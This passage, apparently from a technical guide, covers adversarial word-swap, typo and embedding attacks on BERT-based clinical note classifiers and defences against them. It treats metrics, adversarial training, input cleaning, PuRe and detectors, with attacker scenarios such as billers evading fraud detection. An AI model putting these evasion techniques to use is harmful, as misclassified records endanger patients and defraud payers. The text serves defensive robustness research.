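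A stated similarity limit can be looser than it seems. In the version of TextFooler that Hauser and colleagues ran, the sentence after each word swap had to be at least 0.88 similar to the version just before it, not to the original, so small changes could add up to a large one. When they compared every version with the original instead, the success rate fell from 85 to 25 per cent on news and from 90 to 49 per cent on reviews. With minimum similarities of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, it fell to 7.5 per cent on news and 11 per cent on reviews. BERT was still somewhat vulnerable under these stricter limits, so the 96 to 99 per cent figure does not prove that it is safe.

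*Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a comparison of defences against word swaps, set the same limits for every attack, including a minimum sentence similarity of 0.84, a maximum share of changed words, and a query budget equal to the number of synonyms allowed per word times the number of words. With 50 synonyms per word, a 100-word note would get 5,000 queries and a 1,400-word discharge summary would get 70,000. This budget is sensible for comparing attacks on texts of different lengths, but a hospital's server doesn't allow more queries for longer notes. A tester should also report the success rate at the number of queries the real service would permit.

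The query budget can also affect how much of the text an attack changes. *PivotAttack* (2026), which needs only the model's labels, ties the permitted share of changed words to the number of queries remaining. Readers need to know both the query budget and the limit on changed words to interpret the result of such an attack. *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack* (Zhan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) assessed eight attacks on efficiency and how noticeable the edits were, as well as effectiveness.

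Repeated attempts need reporting too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out, for attacks on chatbots, that counting a success whenever at least one attempt works can raise the success rate through repetition alone. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that an attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, and 98 per cent in 400. A clinical classifier normally gives the same answer to the same record, so repeating an identical edit gains nothing. Each of MedAttacker's restarts is another attempt, but the calculation is only a guide because it assumes independent attempts and MedAttacker uses the results of earlier ones.

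The same arithmetic applies to mistakes by an automatic meaning check. If the check wrongly approves 1 per cent of edits that change the meaning, and its mistakes are independent, an attack that tries 90 meaning-changing edits has about a 60 per cent chance of getting at least one past it. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) argues that some apparent failures of the attacked model may for this reason be failures of the model that checks the edits. Human review of the edits an attack finds therefore becomes more important as the search gets longer.

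### Missed diagnoses and false alarms

A success rate counts every wrong prediction equally. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 patients in the first example have a disease. The classifier detects 180 of them and clears 720 of the other 800 patients, so 900 of its predictions are correct. One attack makes the classifier miss 150 of the detected cases and creates 300 false alarms. Another creates 450 false alarms and causes no new misses. Both attacks have a success rate of 50 per cent, but the classifier misses 170 of the 200 sick patients after the first attack and only 20 after the second.

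Reporting success separately for each original label shows how the two attacks differ. The first attack succeeded on 83 per cent of the detected cases and 42 per cent of the correctly cleared patients. The second succeeded on none of the detected cases and 62.5 per cent of the correctly cleared patients.

Soberano and Condes reported that attacks on radiology models raised the false-negative rate by up to 18 per cent and the false-positive rate by up to 12 per cent. On ECGs, PGD increased missed cases more than false alarms. They gave no such breakdown for clinical notes, where the balance could be quite different.

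Which error matters more depends on what the attacker wants. Someone hiding a fraudulent claim needs a false negative from the fraud detector, while someone seeking a higher payment may need a false positive from a coding model. If the model assigns many codes, the report must also define success, because changing any one of 50 codes is much easier than removing a particular code and leaving the others alone.

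### What a report must state

- The model and its version, the task, the source of the records, and whether the results come from actual runs or a simulation.
- The number of records tested, the number classified correctly before the attack, and the number the attack turned wrong.
- The formula for the success rate, with accuracy before and after the attack.
- What the attack changed: token vectors, words, characters or codes. For vectors, the norm, ε and positions, and whether any text would produce the result.
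- What the attacker could see, the average and maximum number of queries per record, and the number of restarts.
- The limits on changed words and similarity, with the similarity measured against the original record.
- Success rates for each original label, with false negatives and false positives before and after the attack.
- Who reviewed the edits, what they were asked, how they labelled unaltered records, and how many successes kept the label and the clinical meaning.
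- The variation between runs, and a random sample of altered records, including failed attacks.
- For a defence, the accuracy of the same model on clean and attacked records, both with and without the defence.

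## Training the classifier on attacked inputs

Adversarial training runs an evasion attack while the model is still learning, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on whatever the attack finds. With θ for the weights and the other symbols as before, the goal is to

minimise over θ the average over training records of [ max over δ in A of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a transformer, so developers approximate it with an attack that runs in a reasonable time. The trained model may still fail on changes in the set A that the attack misses, or on changes outside A.

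A developer can define A as a set of edits to the text or codes and add edited records to the training set. The developer can instead define A as a region around the token vectors and perturb the vectors during each update, without producing any text.

### Adding edited records

A training set can hold only a tiny fraction of the possible edited versions of a note. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, choose versions that fool the model in its current state. They minimise

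L(x, y) + α · L(edited x, y)

with α = 1, so clean and edited texts count equally. Their procedure is:

1. Train for one epoch (a full pass through the data) on clean texts.
2. Shuffle the texts and attack the model until the successful edits equal 20 per cent of the training set, skipping texts on which the attack fails.
3. Train for one epoch on the clean and edited texts together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice, so that later edits target the partly retrained model.

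The edited text keeps the label y, which is risky in clinical work. If changing "acute" to "severe" also changes the correct answer, the model learns a wrong answer. Invalid edits only inflate the attack's success rate in a test, but they can damage the classifier in training, so clinicians should check the list of permitted substitutions before training starts.

Generating the edited reviews takes up most of the training time. TextFooler needed 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 film reviews. Yoo and Qi's attack, which ranks words by gradient and uses a smaller model to check similarity, needed 5,988 seconds. At those speeds, generating 4,000 edited reviews for a training set of 20,000 would take about 19 hours per epoch with TextFooler and just under 7 with Yoo and Qi's attack.

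Yoo and Qi tested their models with the same attack they had used in training, and found that its success rate fell by up to 70 per cent. The training also gave some protection against a variant that takes its replacement words from BERT's suggestions, although the two attacks rank words and filter candidates in the same way. Training on texts that had been translated into German and back, without any attack, also made some models harder to fool. A developer should run a control of this kind to find out how much of the benefit comes from more varied text.

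### Perturbing the token vectors

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, moved the search from words to vectors. Their classifier was a recurrent network, and each update worked as follows:

1. Rescale the embedding table so that its numbers have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, weighted by how often each word occurs. Without this step, the model could make any perturbation insignificant by learning very large vectors.
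2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to all the token vectors in the text.
3. Perturb the vectors by r = ε · g / ‖g‖, a single step of total length ε in the most damaging direction.
4. Add the loss on the perturbed vectors to the ordinary loss and update the weights, treating r as fixed.

In the earlier two-number example, a step of length 0.4 moves the vector from (0.4, −0.2) to about (0.04, −0.02) and lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.05. The label is still "high risk", but only barely. The weight update then restores some of the lost margin.

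A variant of the method penalises any difference between the predictions on the clean and perturbed vectors. This penalty doesn't require labels, so the classifier can also train on unlabelled text, which hospitals have plenty of. On film reviews, this variant cut the error rate from 7.39 to 5.91 per cent.

PGD takes several steps to find a damaging perturbation, and PGD training updates the weights only at the final point. Each step along the way could also supply a gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, put those gradients to use:

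1. Start with a small random perturbation δ for each text in the batch.
2. Run the model on the perturbed vectors and backpropagate once, which gives gradients for both the weights and δ.
3. Add 1/K of the weight gradient to a running total.
4. Move δ a distance α in the direction that raises the loss, and shrink it if its total length exceeds ε.
5. After K rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the weights once, using the total.

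The model learns from K perturbed copies of each text instead of one. FreeLB raised BERT's score on GLUE, a collection of general language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4.

Zhu and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not to stop an attacker. Miyato and colleagues described their method as "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", since the perturbed vectors match no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. That assumption fails if an intruder can alter vectors on their way to the model.

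### Mixtures of real words

A perturbation of fixed length can point in any direction, including many where there are no words. Synonym-hull methods restrict the perturbed vector to the convex hull of the word's vector and those of its synonyms, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

Suppose that the token at (0.3, 0.1) in the two-number example is the original's only synonym. The hull is then the line segment between the two tokens. The score runs from 0.5 to 0.25 along it, so no mixture changes the label. Training no longer uses (0.0, 0.2), which the model misclassifies but which is not the embedding of any word. If the token at (−0.5, 0.6) is also a synonym, the hull becomes a triangle that extends to that distant token.

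ASCC, from Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, searches the hull with gradients. For the word at position i, the perturbed vector is

v(i) = Σ w(i, j) · E[synonym j]

where the weights w are positive and sum to one, and the word counts as one of its own synonyms. A softmax produces the weights from unrestricted numbers, so the search can adjust those numbers freely without leaving the hull. It also pays a penalty for spreading weight over many words, which pushes each mixture towards a single real one. In one test, dropping this penalty lowered accuracy under the PWWS attack from 75.7 to 61.6 per cent.

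*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces Dirichlet Neighbourhood Ensemble (DNE). During training, DNE randomly mixes each word's embedding with those of its synonyms, then uses gradients to make the mixtures more damaging. At prediction time, it draws several mixtures around each word it receives, typically 16, and averages the model's outputs. If an attacker has already replaced a word, these mixtures surround the replacement, so training has to cover a wider area. DNE therefore also includes synonyms of synonyms during training, at lower weight. Leaving them out lowered accuracy on film reviews under a genetic attack by 45 points.

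These methods worked very well on older networks. On film reviews, a recurrent network's accuracy under a genetic attack was 1.0 per cent with no defence, 20.1 per cent with Miyato-style training and 79.0 per cent with ASCC. Their advantage over other training methods was much smaller on BERT. When Zhou and colleagues tested BERT on pairs of short sentences, its accuracy under the genetic attack was 19.9 per cent with no defence, 58.2 per cent after training on edited texts and 61.6 per cent with DNE.

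BERT may represent "rash" as one token and "exanthem" as several, so a developer needs a rule for lining up the tokens before averaging their embeddings. Single-token diagnosis codes avoid this problem, but codes in the same category are not necessarily synonyms.

### Retraining biomedical models on edited records

Moradi and Samwald provide the broadest biomedical evidence. They fine-tuned their four models again on a mixture of clean and edited records, using typos, word swaps or both, and tested every version on a pool of records containing both kinds of edit. The table gives the gains in percentage points, averaged across the four models and five tasks.

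| Edits used in training | Gain under attack | Gain on clean records |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 11.5 | 1.3 |
| Word swaps | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| Both | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| Average of the three | 11.3 | 2.4 |

Training on typos helped more under attack, while training on word swaps helped more on clean records. The test pooled the two kinds of edit, so it doesn't show whether training on typos protects against word swaps.

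Part of the gain under attack comes from the model improving overall. On the clinical task MedNLI, training on both kinds of edit raised Bio-ClinicalBERT's accuracy under attack from 69.8 to 80.9 per cent and its accuracy on clean records from 86.5 to 90.8 per cent. The gap between the two therefore narrowed from 16.7 to 9.9 points, a useful improvement, but more than half of the original gap remains.

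The same four attack methods produced the edits for both training and testing, so the results don't show how well the retrained models would withstand BBAEG's medical synonyms, BERT-Attack's suggestions, or even TextFooler with a different synonym table. Moradi and Samwald also don't say whether they ran new attacks on the retrained models or reused edits that had fooled the original ones.

Testing a defence on reused edits can make it look far better than it is. Mein, Hartman and Morris (2020), in *FireBERT*, stored texts that TextFooler had altered to fool particular BERT models. On sentence pairs, the original model scored 2.9 per cent, while a second, undefended BERT fine-tuned on ordinary data scored 50.1 per cent. On film reviews, switching to a second BERT in the same way raised accuracy from 0.2 to 82.7 per cent. Accuracy rose without any defence because many of the edits had exploited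 quirks of the original model.

Mein and colleagues then trained BERT on extra texts with synonyms swapped in, which helped much less against a direct attack than the stored sentence pairs suggested. The defended model scored 80.0 per cent on the stored pairs but 31.6 per cent when TextFooler attacked it directly, compared with 12.7 per cent for the undefended model under direct attack. They warn that scores from the two tests are not directly comparable. But the undefended model scored higher under direct attack than on the stored pairs, so a harder test set is unlikely to explain the defended model's lower score.

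The same problem affects one of Yoo and Qi's results. Their retrained BERT correctly classified over 70 per cent of the altered film reviews that had fooled an ordinary BERT, but plain fine-tuning might have achieved much of that improvement.

### Sorting notes by medical specialty

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Specialty Classification Based on Semiadversarial Data Augmentation*, trained BioBERT to sort 3,140 whole patient notes into 18 specialties, some with very few examples. Adding notes altered by TextFooler to the training data lowered accuracy on clean notes from 73.0 to 72.1 per cent. The researchers attribute the drop to excessive edits that distort the boundaries between specialties. But the test set had only about 628 notes, so the drop is roughly six notes and could easily be chance.

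Their alternative stops the attack early. The attack replaces three words at a time with synonyms and keeps versions that lower the model's confidence in the correct specialty without changing its prediction. Training on these "semiadversarial" notes raised clean accuracy to 85.6 per cent. Training on random synonym swaps raised it to 80.3 per cent, so more than half of the gain required no attack. For a small, unbalanced dataset, the main benefit may be the extra varied text.

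Accuracy rose from 20.1 to 65.7 per cent under TextFooler, from 17.2 to 40.9 per cent under BERT-Attack, and from 37.4 to 59.6 per cent under DeepWordBug. None of these attacks had generated the training notes, so this is a better test of transfer than Moradi and Samwald's.

But the defended model had an extra output layer, which adjusts each specialty's score according to the nouns in the note. Zhang and colleagues did not report the model's robustness without this layer. The layer changes the confidence scores that guide these attacks, so it may have disrupted the search as well as improved the classification. Each run used only 200 notes. The study supports trying mild edits on a small clinical dataset, but it doesn't show how much protection they provide by themselves.

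### Comparisons on general text

*Searching for an Effective Defender* compared these methods on BERT. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under TextFooler, in per cent.

| Training | News, clean | News, attacked | Film reviews, clean | Film reviews, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 92.1 | 10.3 |
| Edited texts | 94.4 | 38.6 | 91.9 | 19.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 93.0 | 29.4 |
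| FreeLB with more steps and no bound | 95.1 | 51.5 | 93.2 | 45.3 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 90.4 | 28.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 87.8 | 19.4 |

Training on edited texts helped more than standard FreeLB on news items, which averaged 44 words, and less on reviews, which averaged 208. Longer texts allow far more combinations of edits, so a fixed number of edited copies covers a smaller share. Under BERT-Attack, training on edited reviews raised accuracy only from 5.8 to 7.4 per cent. The method may also do little to protect a model that reads discharge summaries, which are often long.

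ASCC and DNE did poorly partly because the defender and attacker used different synonym lists. When both used the same list, accuracy on attacked news rose from 28.7 to 44.9 per cent for DNE and from 28.2 to 39.0 per cent for ASCC. A hospital can't count on this improvement, because it doesn't control which list a real attacker uses.

Wang and Lin (2025) judged vector perturbation much more harshly in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3, a newer embedding model, on tasks including sentiment, paraphrase and inference. They left out ASCC and DNE because both depend on synonym lists. The results below are percentages for BERT on short film reviews. The training times, however, are for RoBERTa and are given as multiples of ordinary training time. TAVAT is a vector-perturbation method that treats tokens individually.

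| Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 6.6 | 28.1 | 1 |
| PGD | 92.6 | 8.7 | 34.3 | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 92.0 | 8.6 | 31.8 | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 92.6 | 10.7 | 34.3 | 4.2 |
| Label smoothing | 91.8 | 12.3 | 39.2 | 1.1 |
| Temperature scaling (TTSO++) | 91.8 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 1.1 |

PGD training improved accuracy under TextFooler by an average of 1.4 points across BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on four datasets, and FreeLB training improved it by 1.8. In several cases, accuracy fell.

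The last two methods in the table use no attacked inputs. Label smoothing trains the model to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct label. TTSO++, Wang and Lin's own method, divides the model's raw scores by a temperature of at least 10 during training, and by more when the model is uncertain. It raised the same average by 33 points.

This large gain needs a further check, because a defence that alters the confidence scores can stall both attacks without removing the weakness. Wang and Lin discuss this "illusion of robustness" and say that temperature scaling avoids it, but they ran only the default versions of the attacks. A tester should rescale the defended model's scores and repeat the attack before relying on the figure.

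Two differences help explain why FreeLB did much better in the 2021 comparison. The attacks in that comparison had tight limits on similarity and on the number of changed words and queries, whereas Wang and Lin used the looser default settings of the *TextAttack* library. Wang and Lin's perturbations were also small, since five steps of 0.03 from a starting length of 0.05 can reach a length of at most 0.2, far short of their stated bound of 1. Their results are therefore a fair test of the default settings, but not of everything FreeLB can do.

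### Why clean accuracy can rise while word swaps still work

A model trained on a small dataset can overfit to accidental details of its training notes. Training on perturbed vectors discourages this by penalising predictions that change sharply close to those notes. Random noise has less effect because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient and barely changes the loss. Miyato and colleagues found that every version of their method beat the equivalent random noise.

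A word swap usually moves the input well outside this smoothed region. Zhu and colleagues call their perturbations strictly stronger than text edits because the perturbations can reach vectors that no word has. That is true only if the region also contains the vectors of the edited text. A perturbation with a total length of 0.2, spread evenly over 100 tokens, moves each token by 0.02, while the nearest swap in BERT-tiny changes a single number by about 0.03. An attacker leaves most tokens unchanged and moves a few much further.

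Experiments with the size of the region support this explanation. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, the undefended model had 19.1 per cent accuracy on attacked news. PGD training raised this to 21.8 per cent with a bound of 0.01 and to 43.6 per cent with a bound of 0.1. Clean accuracy was similar for the two bounds (94.9 and 95.3 per cent respectively), so it gave almost no indication of robustness.

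For FreeLB without a bound, clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps and accuracy under attack peaked at 30. A developer who chooses the number of steps by clean accuracy will therefore use too few to get the best accuracy under attack.

A larger perturbation region still doesn't directly cover typos, because a typo such as "plaecbo" can add a token, and perturbing the existing vectors can't add another vector. Synonym hulls have the same limitation, so a developer worried about typos needs to include misspelt records in the training data.

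### Costs, and which form suits which attacker

In Wang and Lin's tests, FreeLB took 2.2 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary training, and PGD took 4.1 to 10.2 times as long. Both are well above the factor of 1.5 that Soberano and Condes reported for adversarial training. The 30-step version of FreeLB needs about 30 forward and backward passes per update. Most of these methods add no computation at prediction time, but DNE with 16 mixtures runs the model 16 times per record.

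To defend against a clinician or biller who rewords notes, the best starting point is to train on records edited with both typos and clinician-approved synonyms. The developer should generate new edits each epoch and keep at least one attack method out of training for the final test. If the notes are long, FreeLB with more steps is worth testing as a comparison. Where staff make many typing errors, training on misspelt records is useful even if nobody is attacking the system.

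To defend against a biller who manipulates codes, the training edits should remove codes as well as replace them. A synonym hull could also work if coders approve the groups of interchangeable codes, but none of these studies tested one on clinical codes.

PGD or FreeLB training is the natural defence against an intruder who alters vectors in transit, because it trains the classifier on the same kind of change. The bound and number of steps should allow perturbations at least as large as those the intruder might use. The evidence for this training comes from general text, so the developer would need to measure its benefit on the clinical model.

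Adversarial training does not protect against an attacker who alters the stored embedding table, because the attacker can overwrite a row after training has finished, however robust the original weights were.

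## Cleaning the input and reshaping the token vectors

A developer can try to undo an attacker's edits before the token lookup, limit how far the edits move the token vectors, or hold back suspicious records for a person to check. Most of these defences need less computing time than adversarial training, which leaves the edits in the record and trains the classifier to handle them. But some of them also alter records that no attacker has edited.

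### Correcting misspelt words

A spelling corrector in front of the tokeniser can turn "plaecbo" back into "placebo". It works with any classifier, and staff can read exactly what it changed. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) tested a corrector on six general language tasks. The corrector was a recurrent network trained on random typos. The attacker could put one typo in every word but had to leave its first and last letters in place.

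The attack cut BERT's average accuracy from 86.2 to 6.6 per cent. With the corrector, accuracy was 78.2 per cent on clean text and 35.3 per cent under attack. The 35.3 per cent figure is probably too high, because the attack tried only a tiny sample of the possible typos, and the sentence "the movie was miserable" alone has 431,842,320 permitted versions.

A spelling corrector fails when the attacker finds a typo that it changes to the wrong word. It also doesn't stop synonym substitutions, since every word in "severe STEMI" is spelt correctly.

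### Giving similar words a single code

Jones and colleagues' method, RobEn, groups vocabulary words that share a possible typo, then replaces every word in a group with the group's most frequent member. It doesn't try to recover the original word. "At" and "aunt" can both become "aut", for example, so RobEn may treat them as one word. RobEn gives a typo the same replacement as the most frequent word it could have come from. The developer then fine-tunes BERT on the resulting text.

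With RobEn, BERT's average accuracy was 76.1 per cent on clean text and 71.3 per cent under the worst typos allowed. The defence lowered clean accuracy by ten percentage points. Jones and colleagues could check the worst case directly because most sentences have only a few possible encodings, however many typos they contain. RobEn doesn't protect against synonym swaps, and the test didn't cover typos in a word's first or last letter.

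The Synonym Encoding Method applies the same idea to synonyms. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, start with the most frequent word in the vocabulary and work down, skipping words that already have a code:

1. Find up to ten of the word's nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in a table of word vectors.
2. If any neighbour has a code, copy the code of the closest one. Otherwise, use the word itself as its code.
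3. Give that code to every neighbour that still lacks one.

On film reviews, this raised BERT's accuracy under the PWWS synonym attack from 40.7 to 89.3 per cent and lowered its clean accuracy from 92.3 to 89.5 per cent. But the attacks and the defence used the same word vectors to find synonyms, which favours the defence, as it did with ASCC and DNE. Word swaps drawn from another list or from BERT's suggestions can get past the defence, and so can typos.

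A developer could encode diagnosis codes in the same way by replacing each one with its category. This would block MedAttacker's swaps completely, but the classifier could no longer distinguish diagnoses within a category, and a biller could still omit a code.

### How cleaning can change a diagnosis

A general-purpose spelling corrector can change the meaning of a clinical note that nobody has attacked. Suppose a note reads "Afebrile since starting cycloserine", meaning that the patient's fever has gone since she began taking an antibiotic for tuberculosis. The corrector's dictionary has neither "afebrile" nor "cycloserine", but it does have "febrile" and "cyclosporine", a drug that suppresses the immune system after a transplant. The corrector deletes one letter to get "febrile" and makes two edits to get "cyclosporine". The classifier then receives "febrile since starting cyclosporine",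 so a recovering patient appears to have a fever and a suppressed immune system, which is a medical emergency.

RobEn could make different mistakes on the same note. Its vocabulary is 100,000 common words from general English. If "afebrile" is not among them, RobEn replaces it with BERT's mask token and the finding is lost. "Cyclosporine" and "cycloserine" are each one edit away from the typo "cyclosorine", so if both are in the vocabulary, RobEn could treat them as the same word.

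Whether RobEn merges two such words depends on how often they occur. Merging makes the rarer word more stable, because its typos can no longer give it the other word's code. It also loses information, because the model can no longer distinguish the two words. For a pair that shares typos only with each other, with frequencies p and q (q being the lower), RobEn's formulas reduce to

- weighted gain in stability: 0.7 × q
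- weighted loss of information: 0.3 × 2pq / (p + q)

With the weights that Jones and colleagues chose, RobEn merges "cyclosporine" and "cycloserine" if the first occurs nine times per million words and the second once, because the gain is 0.7 and the loss is 0.54. The loss is always less than 0.6 × q, so RobEn merges any such pair under these weights, however common the words are. It would also merge "hypertension" and "hypotension", which share the typo "hypetension".

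Synonym encoding has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues used word vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart, but a general list of antonyms may not include pairs of medical terms. They tested whether lost distinctions matter by replacing a random 10 per cent of the words in news items with arbitrary words, and a convolutional network's accuracy fell by only 2.4 per cent. But a news item contains many clues to its topic, while a clinical note may contain only one clue that a finding is negated.

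A medical vocabulary can prevent many of these errors. The developer could list the drug and disease names in DrugBank and MeSH, add negations and findings such as "denies" and "afebrile", and apply these rules:

- Never correct a listed word.
- Merge two listed words only if the vocabulary links them to the same drug or disease. This would turn BBAEG's "Clozapinum" back into "clozapine".
- If a misspelling could come from two listed words with different meanings, leave it unchanged and ask a person.

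These rules follow from how the methods work, and a developer would need to test them on real notes. They also weaken the defence a little, because "cyclosorine" now reaches the classifier or a reviewer instead of being merged into a group. An attacker who replaces one correctly spelt drug name with another can still get past all of these rules.

### Replacing the tokeniser and the lookup

*MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022) avoids choosing between candidate words by replacing the tokeniser and the embedding table, leaving the rest of the fine-tuned classifier unchanged. It reads the text one character at a time through three recurrent layers. At each character, these layers output the probability that a word piece ends there and a vector for that piece.

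Jezabek and Singh trained MockingBERT on 64,000 sentences from books. They ran the sentences through BERT's ordinary tokeniser and embedding table and recorded the resulting vectors. They then added typos to some sentences and trained MockingBERT to produce the vectors of the correct spelling. For an ambiguous typo, it can produce a vector somewhere between two words, which the later layers can interpret using the context. The drawback is that it gives staff no corrected text to check.

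The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent on 500 texts from each dataset. The attacker could misspell up to ten words and try four typos for each word.

| Front end | Reviews, clean | Reviews, typos | Reviews, typos and spaces | Short reviews, clean | Short reviews, typos | Short reviews, typos and spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's own | 88.0 | 60.6 | 58.6 | 91.4 | 42.2 | 38.8 |
| RobEn | 78.6 | 72.0 | 53.8 | 75.8 | 72.6 | 33.8 |
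| MockingBERT | 86.8 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 86.2 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

RobEn was better against ordinary typos, especially in short reviews, but a few added or deleted spaces made it perform worse than no defence. MockingBERT handled both typos and spacing changes, and lost less accuracy on clean text. However, it needs to be trained on typos. Without them, its accuracy on misspelt reviews was 56.4 per cent, below that of plain BERT.

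A hospital could add MockingBERT to a classifier that it can't retrain, but should train MockingBERT on clinical notes rather than novels, which seldom mention drugs such as methotrexate. MockingBERT doesn't address synonyms, and it had no training on lookalike characters, such as the digits in "da11as". *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, reports that PIXEL, a model that reads text as an image, is highly resilient to lookalike characters.

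Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, argue that most defences cover only one level of attack (characters, words or whole sentences). They use a language model to reword the text several times, classify every version and average the probabilities. If an altered text scores 0.2 and four rewordings score 0.8 each, the average is 0.68 and the detector still flags it. They tested this on hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. In a clinical note, a rewording could drop a negation, and if the attacker has changed a fact, a faithful rewording will repeat the false version.

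### Pulling synonyms together in the embedding table

A synonym swap does less damage if the two words have nearly the same vector. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, therefore add a penalty to the training loss for each word w in a text:

penalty(w) = average distance from w to its synonyms − average of min(distance from w to a random word, α) + α

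The penalty falls as synonyms move closer and random words move away. Once a random word is at least α away, moving it further doesn't lower the penalty, so the vectors don't keep spreading apart. Yang and colleagues set α to 70 per cent of the average distance between words before training.

In the earlier two-number example, one substitute token lay 0.32 from the original and the other 1.20. Suppose the distant one is the true synonym, the near one is unrelated, and α is 1. The penalty is then 1.20 − 0.32 + 1 = 1.88, and training moves the synonym closer to the original and the unrelated token farther away. Swapping in the synonym flipped the label before training, but it hardly changes the score once the synonym's vector is close to the original's.

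On film reviews, this method raised a convolutional network's accuracy under PWWS from 0.6 to 81.1 per cent and lowered its accuracy on clean text by 1.6 points. In the same test, synonym encoding reached 62.2 per cent and ASCC 74.0. The method also raised a recurrent network's accuracy from 0.2 to 79.0 per cent. It works with BERT too, but Yang and colleagues had to modify BERT's vocabulary first. It adds little to training time because it needs no attacked texts.

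These figures again assume a shared synonym list, and the penalty doesn't protect against other swaps, typos or direct changes to the vectors. It also doesn't reliably separate dangerous pairs, because it compares each word with at most eight others chosen at random. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the chance that "hypotension" is among those chosen for "hypertension" is about 1 in 6,000 per draw. A developer should add such pairs to the comparison by hand. Moving the token vectors also changes the distances between them, so a tester needs to measure those distances again before choosing ε for an embedding-space attack.

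Another penalty keeps the entries of the Jacobian small, which limits how much any small change in the input numbers can change the output. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* describes a 2016 version for text and says it is an open question whether it helps against swapped or deleted letters.

### PuRe: removing the dominant direction

PuRe (short for Purified Representation) acts at the other end of the model, after the last attention layer. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defense without Adversarial Defense*, start from the observation that the final vectors of a BERT model tend to share one dominant direction. They suspect that attackers exploit it, and remove it separately for each input:

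1. Run the text through the model and stack the final vectors of its n tokens into a matrix X, with one row per token and 768 columns for BERT.
2. Find v, the direction of length 1 along which the rows of X are largest overall. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition gives this direction, and PuRe uses a faster, randomised version.
3. Subtract each row's component along v: X ← X − (Xv)vᵀ.
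4. Apply a self-attention step that has no trainable weights, so that each token's vector again draws on the others.
5. Average the rows and pass the result to the output layer.

Suppose a text has three tokens with the final vectors (4, 1), (2, −2) and (5, 0). The dominant direction is (1, 0), so Xv is the list 4, 2, 5. Subtracting these components leaves (0, 1), (0, −2) and (0, 0). This removes the large values that the tokens had in common and keeps the smaller differences between them.

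Ordinary fine-tuning then trains the whole model with these steps in place. PuRe doesn't change the embedding table, and an edit to the record still passes through every attention layer before PuRe acts. The results table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent, first without PuRe and then with it.

| Task | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.1 → 90.9 | 6.3 → 30.4 | 30.4 → 47.2 |
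| Customer reviews | 92.3 → 88.8 | 4.0 → 37.2 | 36.7 → 58.0 |
| Subjective or objective | 97.4 → 96.8 | 25.3 → 67.9 | 63.2 → 80.1 |
| Paraphrases | 84.4 → 82.2 | 2.3 → 17.2 | 3.3 → 16.3 |

On the same film reviews, FreeLB reached only 10.8 per cent accuracy under TextFooler, and PGD training reached 12.6 per cent. PuRe also trained faster than either, multiplying training time by 1.2, compared with 2.6 for FreeLB and 3.3 for PGD. It multiplied prediction time by 1.1. Even with PuRe, TextFooler overturned two thirds of the correct predictions on film reviews.

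Removing the dominant direction explains only part of the gain. On film reviews, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 6.3 to 10.3 per cent with the removal alone, to 16.1 with the extra attention step alone, and to 30.4 with both. Randomness in the calculation of v also contributed. When v was calculated exactly, accuracy under TextFooler was 24.5 per cent on film reviews and only 3.9 per cent on paraphrases, where the undefended model scored 2.3.

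Wang and colleagues speculate that the randomness makes the model harder to attack because its output is less predictable. If so, an attacker might reduce this effect by submitting each version several times and averaging the scores. The randomness could also give the same patient record slightly different scores, which a hospital may not accept.

PuRe worked much less well on Qwen2.5, a generative model, where accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 5.7 to 9.1 per cent and accuracy under TextBugger didn't improve. All the attacks date from before 2021, and none of the texts were clinical. The results also don't cover an intruder who changes the vectors directly. PuRe takes little enough compute to be worth trying on a BERT-based clinical classifier, with long notes in the test set.

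### Flagging suspicious records

A detector is meant to recognise attacked records without changing the classifier. The simplest kind uses word frequency. Attacks often replace a common word with a rarer one, such as "rash" with "exanthem", so the detector replaces rare words with more common synonyms and flags the record if the classifier's confidence changes by more than a set amount.

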